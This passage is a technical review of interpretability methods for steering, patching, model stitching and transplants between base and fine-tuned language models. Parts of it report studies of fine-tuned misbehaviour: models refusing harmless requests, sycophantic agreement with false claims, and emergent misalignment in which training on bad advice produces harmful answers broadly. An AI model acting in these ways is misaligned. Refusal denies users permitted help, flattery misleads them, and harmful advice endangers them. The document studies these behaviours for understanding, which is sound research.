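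On a dataset of moral judgements, however, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter in all five reassignments. The effect in Qwen2.5-7B also followed the meaning more on the taboo questions, in a larger test that varied the symbols and row order.

Multiple-choice results may not hold in free text. Gao and colleagues tested published steering directions on two Llama-2 models. A direction for refusal strongly raised the score of the refusing option but did not make the models refuse more in open-ended answers. A direction for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, failed on multiple choice but worked in free text. A test of a checking regime should therefore examine whether the model actually checks its work, in more than one problem format.

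### Strength, sign and direction of transfer

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes with the strength of the intervention. Jung and colleagues tried six strengths and both signs of their direction. These are the changes in the share of social events, in percentage points. The random effects at strengths 1 to 8 are recomputed from the published comparisons.

| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
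|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

Researchers need to compare an effect with that of random directions at every intervention strength, because the effect of a random direction also grows with strength. Growth alone therefore doesn't show that an effect is specific.

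Strength is measured in standard deviations of natural states along the direction. The effect is clear for pushes either way along it only from 16 standard deviations, far outside the natural range. There is no detectable effect at strengths 1 and 2, where the states are still ordinary. If the effect is proportional to strength, one standard deviation would change the share by only 1 to 1.5 points, too little to detect with 100 stories. The experiment shows that the direction can control the stories, but not that the model uses it when nobody intervenes, and Jung and colleagues do not claim that it does.

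Testing an intervention with both signs helps avoid mistaking general damage to the model's output for a specific effect. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, both signs at strength 8 lowered the share of social events, by 11.7 and 13.9 percentage points, and most of the stories became incoherent. The negative sign was expected to lower that share, so testing it alone would have seemed to confirm the prediction. At strength 16, no story contained any recognisable event.

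For swaps, the equivalent control is to exchange donor and recipient. A state from a checking run should start checking in a calculating run, and a state from the calculating run should stop it in the checking run. Damage stops a behaviour much more easily than it starts one, but it can do both. When Mehrafarin and colleagues retested patches with random vectors, a fifth still gave the right answer.

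### Held-out data and a fresh baseline

Researchers usually try many layers and strengths and report the best. If an intervention has no effect at any of 28 layers, and the accuracy measured at each has an independent standard error of 4 points, the best layer will still appear to improve accuracy by about 8 points. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the layer and strength on one set of examples and measuring the effect on another.

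*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* chose the layer for each benchmark on 100 training examples. Choosing it on the test data would have inflated the average accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Dura and colleagues, by contrast, selected heads separately for each problem and measured their joint effect on the same problem. Jung and colleagues picked OLMo over Gemma after a pilot with 30 random seeds, then included those seeds in the main experiment's 100. This probably didn't inflate the gain at strength 16, because the gain was smaller in the pilot (12.8 points) than in the full set (17.1 points).

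Researchers also need to rerun the untreated baseline under the same conditions as the intervention. Jung and colleagues generated 100 untreated stories for each intervention strength, always with the same seeds, yet the average share of social events was 39.5 per cent in one batch and 41.0 per cent in another. Reusing an old baseline is especially risky if researchers chose the problems because the model had failed on them.

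The baseline should get as many attempts as the intervention. Mehrafarin and colleagues report that patching recovers the right answer on 99.5 per cent of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B solves 8.7 per cent when it answers directly. But they count a problem as solved by patching if any patch works, whereas the direct baseline gets one answer per problem. The noise experiment had about 650 successful patches per problem, which suggests roughly 2,500 attempts. If each meaningless edit had an independent 1 in 500 chance of giving the right answer, 2,500 attempts would produce at least one success on 99.3 per cent of problems.

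Comparing the average patch with the average direct answer avoids this problem. The patches worked about a quarter of the time, roughly three times as often as a direct answer, so patching does help. To support the 99.5 per cent figure, Mehrafarin and colleagues would have to make the same 2,500 attempts with the untreated model or with random vectors.

Gao and colleagues recommend matching each claim about steering to the evidence it needs. The same can be done for swaps:

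| Control | Rival explanation | Claim it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-swap | The code changes the run even without new information | The effect comes from the donor's state |
| Encode-decode without an edit | The mapping damages the state | The effect comes from the edit |
| Many matched random directions | Any push of this size would do | This direction matters |
| Shuffled donor | Any natural state would do | The effect depends on what the donor and recipient share |
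| Donor in the same regime from another problem | The swap copies numbers or an answer | The regime itself transfers |
| Changed answer format | The swap favours a letter or a phrase | The effect follows the meaning |
| Several strengths | Only extreme states have an effect | The network responds to this part of the state within its natural range |
| Both signs, or donor and recipient exchanged | The edit merely breaks the behaviour | The recovered part controls the behaviour |
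| Held-out data | The best of many settings looks good by luck | The effect will recur on new examples |
| Fresh baseline with equal attempts | The model would have succeeded anyway with more tries | The intervention improves performance |

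## Transplants between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Two runs of one network use the same coordinates, but two different networks may not. The 17th number of the residual stream could help encode a language in one model and a verb tense in another, so copying it across would produce nonsense.

Transplanting is easiest between a base model and a version fine-tuned from it. Their layers and vectors match in size, and fine-tuning usually changes the base model's weights only a little, so most directions keep their meaning. Researchers can therefore copy a state directly, without the learned map that independently trained models usually need.

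*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested this assumption on five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Fitting a rotation to align the two sets of coordinates raised the average effect of a transplant only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits, so there was almost no misalignment to correct.

### Same input, different models

The basic design, called cross-model activation patching, works like an ordinary swap, except that the donor and recipient are two models running on the same input. Researchers replace one component's state in the recipient with the donor's, then compare the recipient's output with those of both unaltered models.

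In a transplant, the base model and its fine-tuned version process the same text. Their states differ because of the fine-tuning, so the transplant shows where the effects of the fine-tuning are present. A swap between two inputs uses the same weights with different texts, and shows where information about the difference between the texts travels.

Copying the states of all tokens at one layer is also informative here because the recipient's later layers have their own weights, so the output can differ from the donor's, unlike in a swap within one model.

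Another advantage of transplants is that they don't need a second prompt. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), Pham, Borkakoty and Hou trained language models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two contradictory biographies, for example with different universities. An ordinary swap needs a donor prompt about another person, who differs in more than the university. The researchers instead trained a second copy of each model without the contradictions and used the same prompt in both. Copying the attention output of the best single layer flipped the answer in 21 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 24 to 73 per cent for ordinary swaps. For real-world facts, the transplants flipped only 14 to 43 per cent of answers, but there the second copy's original training data may have included both versions of a fact.

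### Copying attention heads in an entity-tracking task

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked what one box contained. The base model was right 66 per cent of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82 per cent.

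The researchers first found 72 attention heads that could match the base model's accuracy when the output of each remaining head was replaced with its average. The same 72 heads reached 72 to 73 per cent accuracy in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic. The researchers then copied the outputs of groups of heads from the fine-tuned models into the base model. Copying the "value fetchers", which attend from the last token to the right object and retrieve it, raised the base model to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Copying the "position transmitters", which pass on the object's position in the text, produced part of the gain.

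The rest of the base model could evidently use these outputs unchanged, which fits Prakash and colleagues' view that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had. But the experiment does not show that fine-tuning changed the value fetchers themselves, because their output contains the results of all the earlier steps, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example. The partial gain from the position transmitters suggests that some of the improvement arises before the value fetchers.

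### Copying the key-value cache

Fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour by altering how it processes the prompt or how it generates the answer. Swapping the key-value cache between the base and fine-tuned models separates these possibilities, because the cache is the only route from earlier tokens to later ones. Loos and Eberle (2026) used this method in *KV-Cache Patching* to study twelve fine-tuned behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They copied the cache in both directions, covering all prompt tokens but the last, the whole prompt, or the whole prompt and each answer token after the recipient model generated it.

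| Behaviour learned in fine-tuning | Base model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step when told not to | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Dispositions: harmful answers on many topics after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false claims about geography | Appears in part, and more with a larger extent | Mostly disappears |
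| Capabilities: extracting records, parsing sentences into labels, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation | Absent, except partly for transcription | Mostly remains |

There were exceptions. Llama still reasoned step by step with the base cache, and writing in lower case transferred only about halfway in Qwen2.5. Some dispositions were also rare even after fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers 7.2 per cent of the time. The base model never did so with its own cache, but did so 4.8 per cent of the time with the largest transplant from the fine-tuned cache.

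The base model can already produce all four conventions if a prompt asks for them, so the transplanted cache may work like an instruction. Loos and Eberle compare it to learned steering that fine-tuning writes into the prompt's representation. The capabilities did not transfer, apparently because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't put them in the cache. A cache can carry new skills, since other researchers have trained caches that do.

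Loos and Eberle extended the copied part of the cache one token at a time to find out which tokens mattered. At each step, they measured whether the recipient's next-token probabilities were closer to the base model's (a score of 0) or the fine-tuned model's (1). In Qwen2.5, the score jumped at the markers that separate chat turns, at the word "Qwen" and the comma after it in the standard system prompt, and at the last token before the answer. The user's own text made little difference. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt. For conventions and dispositions, its score was still only 0.02 to 0.17 once the base model had received the cache up to the end of the user's text, and nearly all of the shift came from the template tokens after that. Template tokens are identical in every training example, which probably makes it easy for fine-tuning to store a general habit in them.

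Copying mostly left the answers coherent. The one large exception occurred when the fine-tuned models parsed sentences using the base model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. In that case, 17 per cent of Qwen2.5's outputs, 34 per cent of Llama's and 41 per cent of Qwen3.5's got stuck repeating labels or closing brackets. Accuracy fell too, but this is poor evidence that the fine-tuned models normally need their own cache for parsing, because the combination of two models broke down. This was perhaps because the fine-tuned model had to track its open brackets through keys and values that the base model had computed.

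Whether a fine-tuned model depends on its cache also varies with its training. For German in Qwen2.5, transplanting the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model produced 78 to 97 per cent German answers across all learning rates in the main series of tests. Transplanting the base model's cache into the fine-tuned model removed German completely at the standard learning rate, but 64 per cent of answers stayed German at ten times that rate and 86 per cent at twenty times. A finding that "the behaviour is in the cache" may therefore not hold for another model with the same behaviour.

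### Exchanging layers and token positions

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked where in the network fine-tuning changes a judgement. One method was model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. This has the same effect as copying the states of all tokens at the layer where they join. Laubrock also copied the states of only some tokens, such as those in the text being judged or in the question after it.

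In one task, models had to classify statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false. Laubrock scored the models by d′, which is positive if a model's preferences separate true statements from false ones, 0 if they don't, and negative if they rank them the wrong way round. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 7B and from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum, in Apertus 1.5 8B.

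Stitching traced most of the improvement to layers 9 to 16 in both models. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned states of the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82 per cent of the improvement. It still transferred 75 per cent when the statement came before the question and the model therefore processed it without information about the task. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation although they had never been trained on it. In Apertus, by contrast, the statement's states transferred at most 23 per cent, whereas the states of the tokens after it transferred 96 per cent at layer 10.

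The result depends heavily on which layer is transplanted. In OLMo 2, the share that the statement's states transferred fell from 82 per cent at layer 12 to 33 per cent at layer 16 and to zero from layer 20 onward, because by then the information was in the states of later tokens. Someone who tested only layer 20 would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had not changed the statement's representation.

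### Hybrids outside the range of both models

A model assembled from two checkpoints should behave like something in between if each part simply contributes its share of the change. Laubrock's hybrids often did not. In another task, models judged whether people or AI systems had written summaries of textbook chapters. Apertus gave these results:

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
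| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |

Full fine-tuning lowered d′ by 0.47, but transplanting only the fine-tuned lower layers into the base model lowered it by 0.93, or 198 per cent of the full difference. Transplanting only the fine-tuned first layer instead raised d′ to 0.73, higher than in either original model.

Fine-tuning may have made two opposing changes, with the upper layers learning to compensate for some of the harm done by the lower ones. This fits the table, where replacing base upper layers with fine-tuned ones raises d′ by 0.46 when the lower layers are fine-tuned but by only 0.16 when they are from the base model. Alternatively, the base model's upper layers may handle unfamiliar states badly. This has some support, since the hybrid with d′ = −0.50 assigned only 39 per cent of its probability to the two permitted answers,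 compared with 68 per cent for the base model and 83 per cent for the fine-tuned one.

As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and tested them on judging whether statements about various facts were true, a judgement that fine-tuning had hardly changed. No Apertus hybrid fell more than 0.02 outside its parents' range, so stitching doesn't disrupt the model in general. However, the models were good at this task and close to chance on the summaries, where a slight disturbance can reorder many texts. Laubrock acknowledges that the right control would be a judgement near chance that fine-tuning left unchanged.

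Overshoot also occurred when performance was far above chance. On negated statements, OLMo 2 with eight base layers below fine-tuned ones reached a d′ of 3.76, against 3.20 for the fully fine-tuned model. Near the top of the scale, this difference is small, equivalent to ranking 99.6 rather than 98.8 per cent of true–false pairs correctly.

When a hybrid overshoots, the percentages lose their usual meaning. The lower layers of Apertus clearly matter to the change, but the 198 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of the change they cause in the intact model, where they work with upper layers that also changed.

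### Halves that were never trained together

Zhou used the same four combinations to measure how far a change in the late layers depends on changes in the earlier ones. The measure starts at the first token where the base and the fine-tuned model would make different choices. Y is the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus that of the base model's, and the first word in each bracket names the source of the lower layers:

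- gain above base layers = Y(base, fine-tuned) − Y(base, base)
- gain above fine-tuned layers = Y(fine-tuned, fine-tuned) − Y(fine-tuned, base)
- dependence = gain above fine-tuned layers − gain above base layers

The dependence is the interaction term of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, with two models in place of two inputs. A positive value means the fine-tuned late layers work better on the states they were trained with than on the base model's states, and zero means they work equally well on both.

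| Fine-tuned late layers | Gain above base layers | Gain above fine-tuned layers | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics), mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

The late layers of OpenMath2 keep their full effect when stacked on layers without the mathematical training, while those of the instruction-tuned models keep only about a third of theirs.

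These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers as plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One model in each pair learned to respond to requests in ordinary language, and the other to invented codes such as "::DAX::". The codes raised the dependence by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. It rose in all six pairs of runs, by between 2.1 and 9.5 logits. Presumably the base model's lower layers can already recognise a request for JSON, while only the fine-tuned lower layers can link the codes to formats.

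If a transplant succeeds, the recipient can use the donor's part as it is. This is fairly strong evidence when the effect is large and specific, because no training fitted the two halves to each other. A failure has at least two possible explanations: the transplanted part may not contain the change, or it may contain the change but need something else from the donor that the recipient lacks. In an extreme case, fine-tuning trains the lower layers to set a flag and the upper layers to act on it. Transplanting either half alone then does nothing, as in the AND network, because the behaviour needs both. A transplanted reasoning regime could have no effect in a base model for the same reason. The backtracking direction may be an example, since it works in a reasoning model but not in the base model it came from.

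### Copying weights instead of activations

A component's activation depends on everything before it, so transplanting the activation can't show which weights fine-tuning changed to produce the behaviour. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore copied a component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, where the component runs on the base model's own inputs.

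Copying activations from a fine-tuned network into its base version can give different results from copying weights. Suppose a network has a neuron A, which multiplies its input by w, and a head H, which outputs A's result unchanged. Fine-tuning changes w from 0 to 1 and leaves H alone, so for an input of 1 the output rises from 0 to 1. Copying the fine-tuned activation of either A or H into the base network raises its output to 1. Copying A's weight does too, but copying H's weights leaves the output at 0 because fine-tuning didn't change them.

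Sun and colleagues scored each component by its recovery, as in an ordinary swap, but measured recovery with F instead of the logit difference. F is the similarity between a state inside the model and a direction that represents an instruction, such as writing everything in capital letters. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, whereas copying weights identified neurons in the early layers. The two methods' top-ranked components overlapped little.

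In further tests, disabling a few of the top heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the capital-letters instruction, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues then traced which neurons feed the top 20 heads. Weight patching had also found an average of 51 per cent of these neurons, though the average over six instructions was lower, at 35 per cent. The researchers conclude that the early neurons carry the change and the heads collect it and pass it on.

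Their method may exaggerate this contrast. They copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same keys and values. A head that fine-tuning changed mainly through its keys or values would therefore score too low. Testing one component at a time can also miss groups of components that work only together. Sun and colleagues found that disabling early neurons had little effect until they had disabled enough of them.

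Exact tests are also slow. Testing every neuron of Llama-2-13B took about 20 days of computing. An approximation that multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of F took 28 seconds, but only 49 per cent of its top 1,000 neurons were also in the exact test's top 1,000.

Model stitching lies between the two methods because it transplants all the weights of a block of layers at once. Laubrock therefore takes the stitching results to show which layers hold the weights that carry a difference, not where the model computes it.

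### Heads shared by separately trained misaligned models

Fine-tuned versions of one base model can also exchange states with each other. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful advice about one subject makes it give harmful answers about many others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. From each fine-tuned model, they copied one attention head at a time into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's state towards a direction that separates harmful from harmless answers.

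Three heads ranked in the top five of 368 in all three models. Independent random rankings would almost never overlap this much, but these rankings weren't independent. Haseeb and Tahir built all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written, and used the same random seed for all three training runs. Heads just below the layer where they measured the effect probably also had an advantage in every model.

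They then replaced each model's top five heads with the base model's versions while it answered nine questions 16 times each. The table gives the share of coherent but harmful answers, in per cent:

| Model trained on | Unaltered | Top five heads from the base model | Random heads from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
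| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets from the same layers. In every model, the selected heads lowered the rate more than any of the ten random sets did, and the answers did not become less coherent. This is good evidence that the misaligned models depend on the selected heads, although much of the medical model's behaviour must come from other parts of the model.

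Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three shared heads have the same function in each model by copying the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another. They measured the recipient's preference for a fixed harmful answer over a harmless one. On their recovery scale, 0 is the recipient's preference with the base model's heads, and 1 is its preference with its own heads.

The average recovery ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model. The apparent overshoot in the second figure comes mostly from averaging ratios. On one question, the two preferences that define the scale differed by only about 0.02, and the recovery was 2.73. Taking the ratio of the average changes instead gives about 0.96.

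The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, but this doesn't show that the models share a circuit, because the heads' outputs also contain what earlier components computed. All three models also inherited these heads from the same base model, where they may already have had a similar function.

As a control, Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth model on harmless medical advice and replaced the same five heads as in the medical model with their base versions. The fourth model's preference for harmful answers barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147, so the replacement doesn't make every fine-tuned model prefer harmless answers. But this control covers only ten pairs of fixed answers and includes no matched test of what the model writes. Harmless training may also have changed those heads so little that the replacement inserted almost the same values. A more demanding control would use the harmless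 model as a donor. If its three heads restored a misaligned model's preference as well as those of another misaligned model, the transfer would have little to do with misalignment.

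## Transplants between networks with different internal coordinates

Separately trained networks need not share coordinates, because renumbering a network's hidden units, together with the weights attached to them, doesn't change what it computes. The state (5, 0, 1) in one network may correspond to (0, 1, 5) in another. The networks may also have different numbers of hidden units. A transplant between such networks needs a map that translates the donor's states into the recipient's coordinates, which researchers usually have to learn from data. If the transplant then works, its success may be due more to the map than to the donor.

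### Joining two networks with a map

Model stitching feeds the lower layers of a donor A into the upper layers of a recipient B through a map S:

stitched(x) = upper_B( S( lower_A(x) ) )

S is normally affine, so it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Both networks stay frozen. The usual score is relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the recipient's own.

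Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique in 2015 for image networks. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrids often came close to the accuracy of the original networks, and that early layers sometimes fitted even when the donor had learned a different task. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined networks with very different architectures, such as a transformer and a convolutional network.

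Csiszárik and colleagues compared two ways to fit S:

- Direct matching minimises the distance between S(lower_A(x)) and lower_B(x), the state that the recipient itself has for the same input. This is a least-squares problem and needs no labels.
- Task-loss matching minimises the stitched network's error on the task, by gradient descent through the recipient's upper layers.

The stitched pairs were convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, task-loss matching reached nearly the recipient's full accuracy at most layers, and at least 80 per cent of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did well at some layers, but accuracy collapsed at others. It penalises errors in all directions equally, although later layers may be sensitive to only a few.

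### A stitch between networks that encode different things

Suppose every picture shows a 0 on a red background or a 1 on a green one. Network A uses only the colour, and its state a is 1 for red and −1 for green. Network B uses only the shape. Its state r measures roundness, which is 1 or 3 for zeros and −1 or −3 for ones, with both values equally common for each digit. B gives "0" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−r)). The two networks rely on different cues, so a good similarity test should distinguish them, even though each cue predicts the other in these pictures.

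| State that B's upper half receives | Mean squared distance from B's own state | Task loss | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, from B itself | 0 | 0.181 | 100% |
| 2a, from direct matching | 1 | 0.127 | 100% |
| 10a, further along the path of task-loss training | 65 | 0.00005 | 100% |

With task-loss matching, the stitched network answers every question correctly and has a lower loss than B alone. The loss keeps falling as the states grow, so training pushes them far outside B's natural range of −3 to 3. The loss normally used in distributed alignment search favours exaggerated states for the same reason. Direct matching also gives correct answers to every question, but it leaves a fifth of the variance in r unexplained, so its map is missing something. Both maps fail on a red 1, for which B alone gives "1" and both stitched networks give "0".

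Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, ran experiments of this kind with handwritten digits, using task-loss matching. They trained one network to classify the digit while the background colour varied at random, and another to classify the colour while the digit varied. On pictures where each digit had its own colour, they could stitch the colour network into the digit network at all five places they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone. They then replaced the digits with plain patches of colour and stitched these into a network trained only on greyscale digits. Accuracy was 100 per cent, compared with the network's 99 per cent on digits.

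Stitching can succeed even when the donor is not a network. Smith and colleagues drew a random vector for each class, scattered noisy copies around it, and stitched these points into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5 per cent when the points were inserted before the first or second block of layers, 97 per cent before the third, and 100 per cent from the fourth on, compared with 76 per cent for the classifier on real photographs. An affine map can do this because it only has to send each cluster to some point that the recipient assigns to the right class. When they increased the noise so that the clusters overlapped, stitching accuracy fell.

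Sentences from early and late in a solution also form clusters, which can make a transplant test of recovered dynamics misleading. A map trained until the recipient starts to check its work could succeed with any donor whose states distinguish late sentences from early ones, even if the donor has no checking regime.

### Layers that match other layers better than themselves

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched every ordered pair of 16 small image networks, at all combinations of layers. Late donor layers fitted almost every earlier layer of the recipient, although the researchers had expected each donor layer to fit one or two recipient layers at a similar depth. Stitches with untrained networks mostly failed, so the stitching maps were not powerful enough to solve the task alone.

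One explanation is that late layers keep more detail about the image than researchers assumed. Another is that the map needs to pass on only the class, and does so by producing an unnatural state that makes the recipient output that class. Hernandez and colleagues measured how far the stitched states were from the recipient's natural ones. The distances usually supported the second explanation, but too weakly to settle the matter.

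Balogh and Jelasity (2024) provided better evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They stitched networks to themselves, where the right answer is known because each layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. They also tested whether a layer's best match in a separately trained copy was the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer, with both methods judged by the accuracy of the stitched network.

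| Test | Network | Task-loss matching | Direct matching | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | ResNet-18 | 64% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Same network | Small vision transformer | 24% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Separately trained copy | ResNet-18 | 35% | 66% | 12.5% |
| Separately trained copy | Small vision transformer | 10% | 12% | 8.3% |

Task-loss training started from the directly matched map. When a layer was stitched to itself, this map changed nothing, so training moved away from a perfect answer. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise states that do not belong to a given layer. They could often separate the task-trained states from natural ones completely, even when the stitched network was highly accurate. Directly matched states looked natural whenever the stitch worked well.

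Direct matching is the safer way to fit the map, but the bottom row shows that it can barely identify layers across separately trained transformers, the architecture that language models use. Task-loss matching is still useful for negative conclusions. If even a map trained on the task cannot make the recipient work, the donor's state probably lacks something the recipient needs, or has it in a form that an affine map cannot translate.

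### Maps in both directions and inputs the donor confuses

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that one successful map is never enough to show that two states are functionally similar. They call two states functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the answer once the other is known. They prove that, with an ideal recipient and no limits on the map, a perfect stitch from A to B exists exactly when B's state adds no such information to A's. A's state may still add information to B's, so a claim of similarity also needs a map from B to A. They propose scoring similarity by the lower of the two relative accuracies.

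The result also depends on which maps the researcher allows. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a layer's input can always be mapped to its output by the layer itself, while the reverse may fail because the layer discards information. Hernandez and colleagues found nearly the opposite with simple maps. Late states stitched easily into early layers because they still contained the class, but early states did not stitch into late layers, presumably because a simple map can't compute what the skipped layers compute.

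Requiring a map in each direction does not rule out the colour example either. Roundness predicts colour as reliably as colour predicts roundness, so both stitches give the right answer every time. The two networks are functionally similar for this task by Almudévar and Ortega's definition, but they are not representationally similar, which would require them to carry the same information about the whole picture.

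Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) change the inputs used to fit the map in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the donor's state is almost the same as for the original. They then fit the map to reproduce the recipient's response to this synthetic image. In the colour example, A cannot distinguish a red 0 from a red 1. If the synthetic images contain both digits equally often in each colour, a does not help predict r. The best map is then S(a) = 0, so the stitched network can only guess.

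The same thing happened with real image classifiers. One donor had learned to rely on a coloured pixel that indicated the class, while the recipient had learned from ordinary photographs. With ordinary stitching, the hybrid agreed closely with the recipient in the deeper layers. When the stitch was fitted on the synthetic images instead, agreement soon fell to chance. Two networks trained on the same photographs from different starting weights still agreed much better under this fitting. The method needs the recipient's own responses as targets. When Athanasiadis and colleagues used the original class labels instead, the misleading success returned.

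They tested the method only on image classifiers. It relies on changing the input gradually, which is possible with pixels but not with words, so applying it to language models would require another way to find texts that the donor treats as identical.

### Exchanging only a shared variable

A stitch replaces the recipient's whole state. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, exchanges only part of it, which makes the method a version of distributed alignment search for two networks. Each network gets its own rotation matrix Q, up to a scale factor, and training tries to place the shared variable in the same k coordinates of both. The edited state is

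h′ = Q_B⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A ],

where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero.

The training includes swaps from A to B, from B to A, and within each network, and the reported accuracy is for the worst swap direction. Swaps within a network make the method less likely to use directions in the internal state that are unrelated to the behaviour. Comparing n networks takes n matrices, while one-way stitches between all of them take n(n − 1).

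Grant used small networks trained on counting tasks like those of Grant and colleagues. Exchanging as few as four dimensions transferred the behaviour between two GRUs that differed only in their starting weights. Ordinary stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of only two dimensions. This shows a weakness of stitching, which can succeed with just one workable recipient state for each behaviour, without capturing the natural variation among the recipient's states. It can also use donor directions that the donor itself does not use.

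Exchanges between a GRU and a transformer mostly failed, as expected if the transformer recounts the tokens at every step instead of keeping a running count. Two standard measures of geometric similarity did not detect this difference. The method also distinguished between GRUs trained on different counting tasks, in which the correct number of responses was the token count, its remainder after division by four, or the count rounded to a multiple of three. A single numeric variable described each network well, but its values transferred less well between tasks than within a task.

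The rotations are still trained on behaviour, so they could inflate effects or act through routes the network does not normally use, as in distributed alignment search. Grant acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity.

Comparing geometry alone can also make two networks look more different than they are. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* examines a video model that represents the direction in which objects move. Removing the activation directions that encode motion at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random ones. When the study compared such sets of directions, their alignment was only 0.35, but the retained causal effect was 0.99. A measure that allows for linear maps found nearly perfect alignment between the model and a larger version. Low overlap between raw directions is therefore weak evidence that two networks lack a common variable.

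### Translating a language model's cache

Companies often switch between a small and a large language model in the middle of a conversation, and the new model then has to reread everything. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, avoid this by translating the first model's key-value cache. For each attention head of the recipient, they fit a linear map from the keys or values of several donor layers:

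W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the donor's values for about 128,000 tokens of ordinary text, Y contains the recipient's values for the same tokens, and λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. Before fitting the keys, the researchers undo the rotation that marks each token's position, and afterwards they apply the recipient's rotation. They fit the maps by direct matching, without using benchmark answers.

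The table shows what share of its normal accuracy the recipient keeps when it uses a translated cache. In the third column, accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores zero.

| Donor → recipient | Average of five benchmarks | Average above guessing | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 36.6% |
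| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

The first row is strong evidence that the two Qwen3 models store a text's content in ways that a linear map can translate, since a recipient can't solve word problems without the numbers in them. The averages for the last two rows seem good only because four of the five benchmarks are multiple choice. In every pair but the first, the largest loss is on GSM8K, where the recipient has to write out a solution. Anyone who wants to transplant a reasoning regime should therefore test it on written reasoning.

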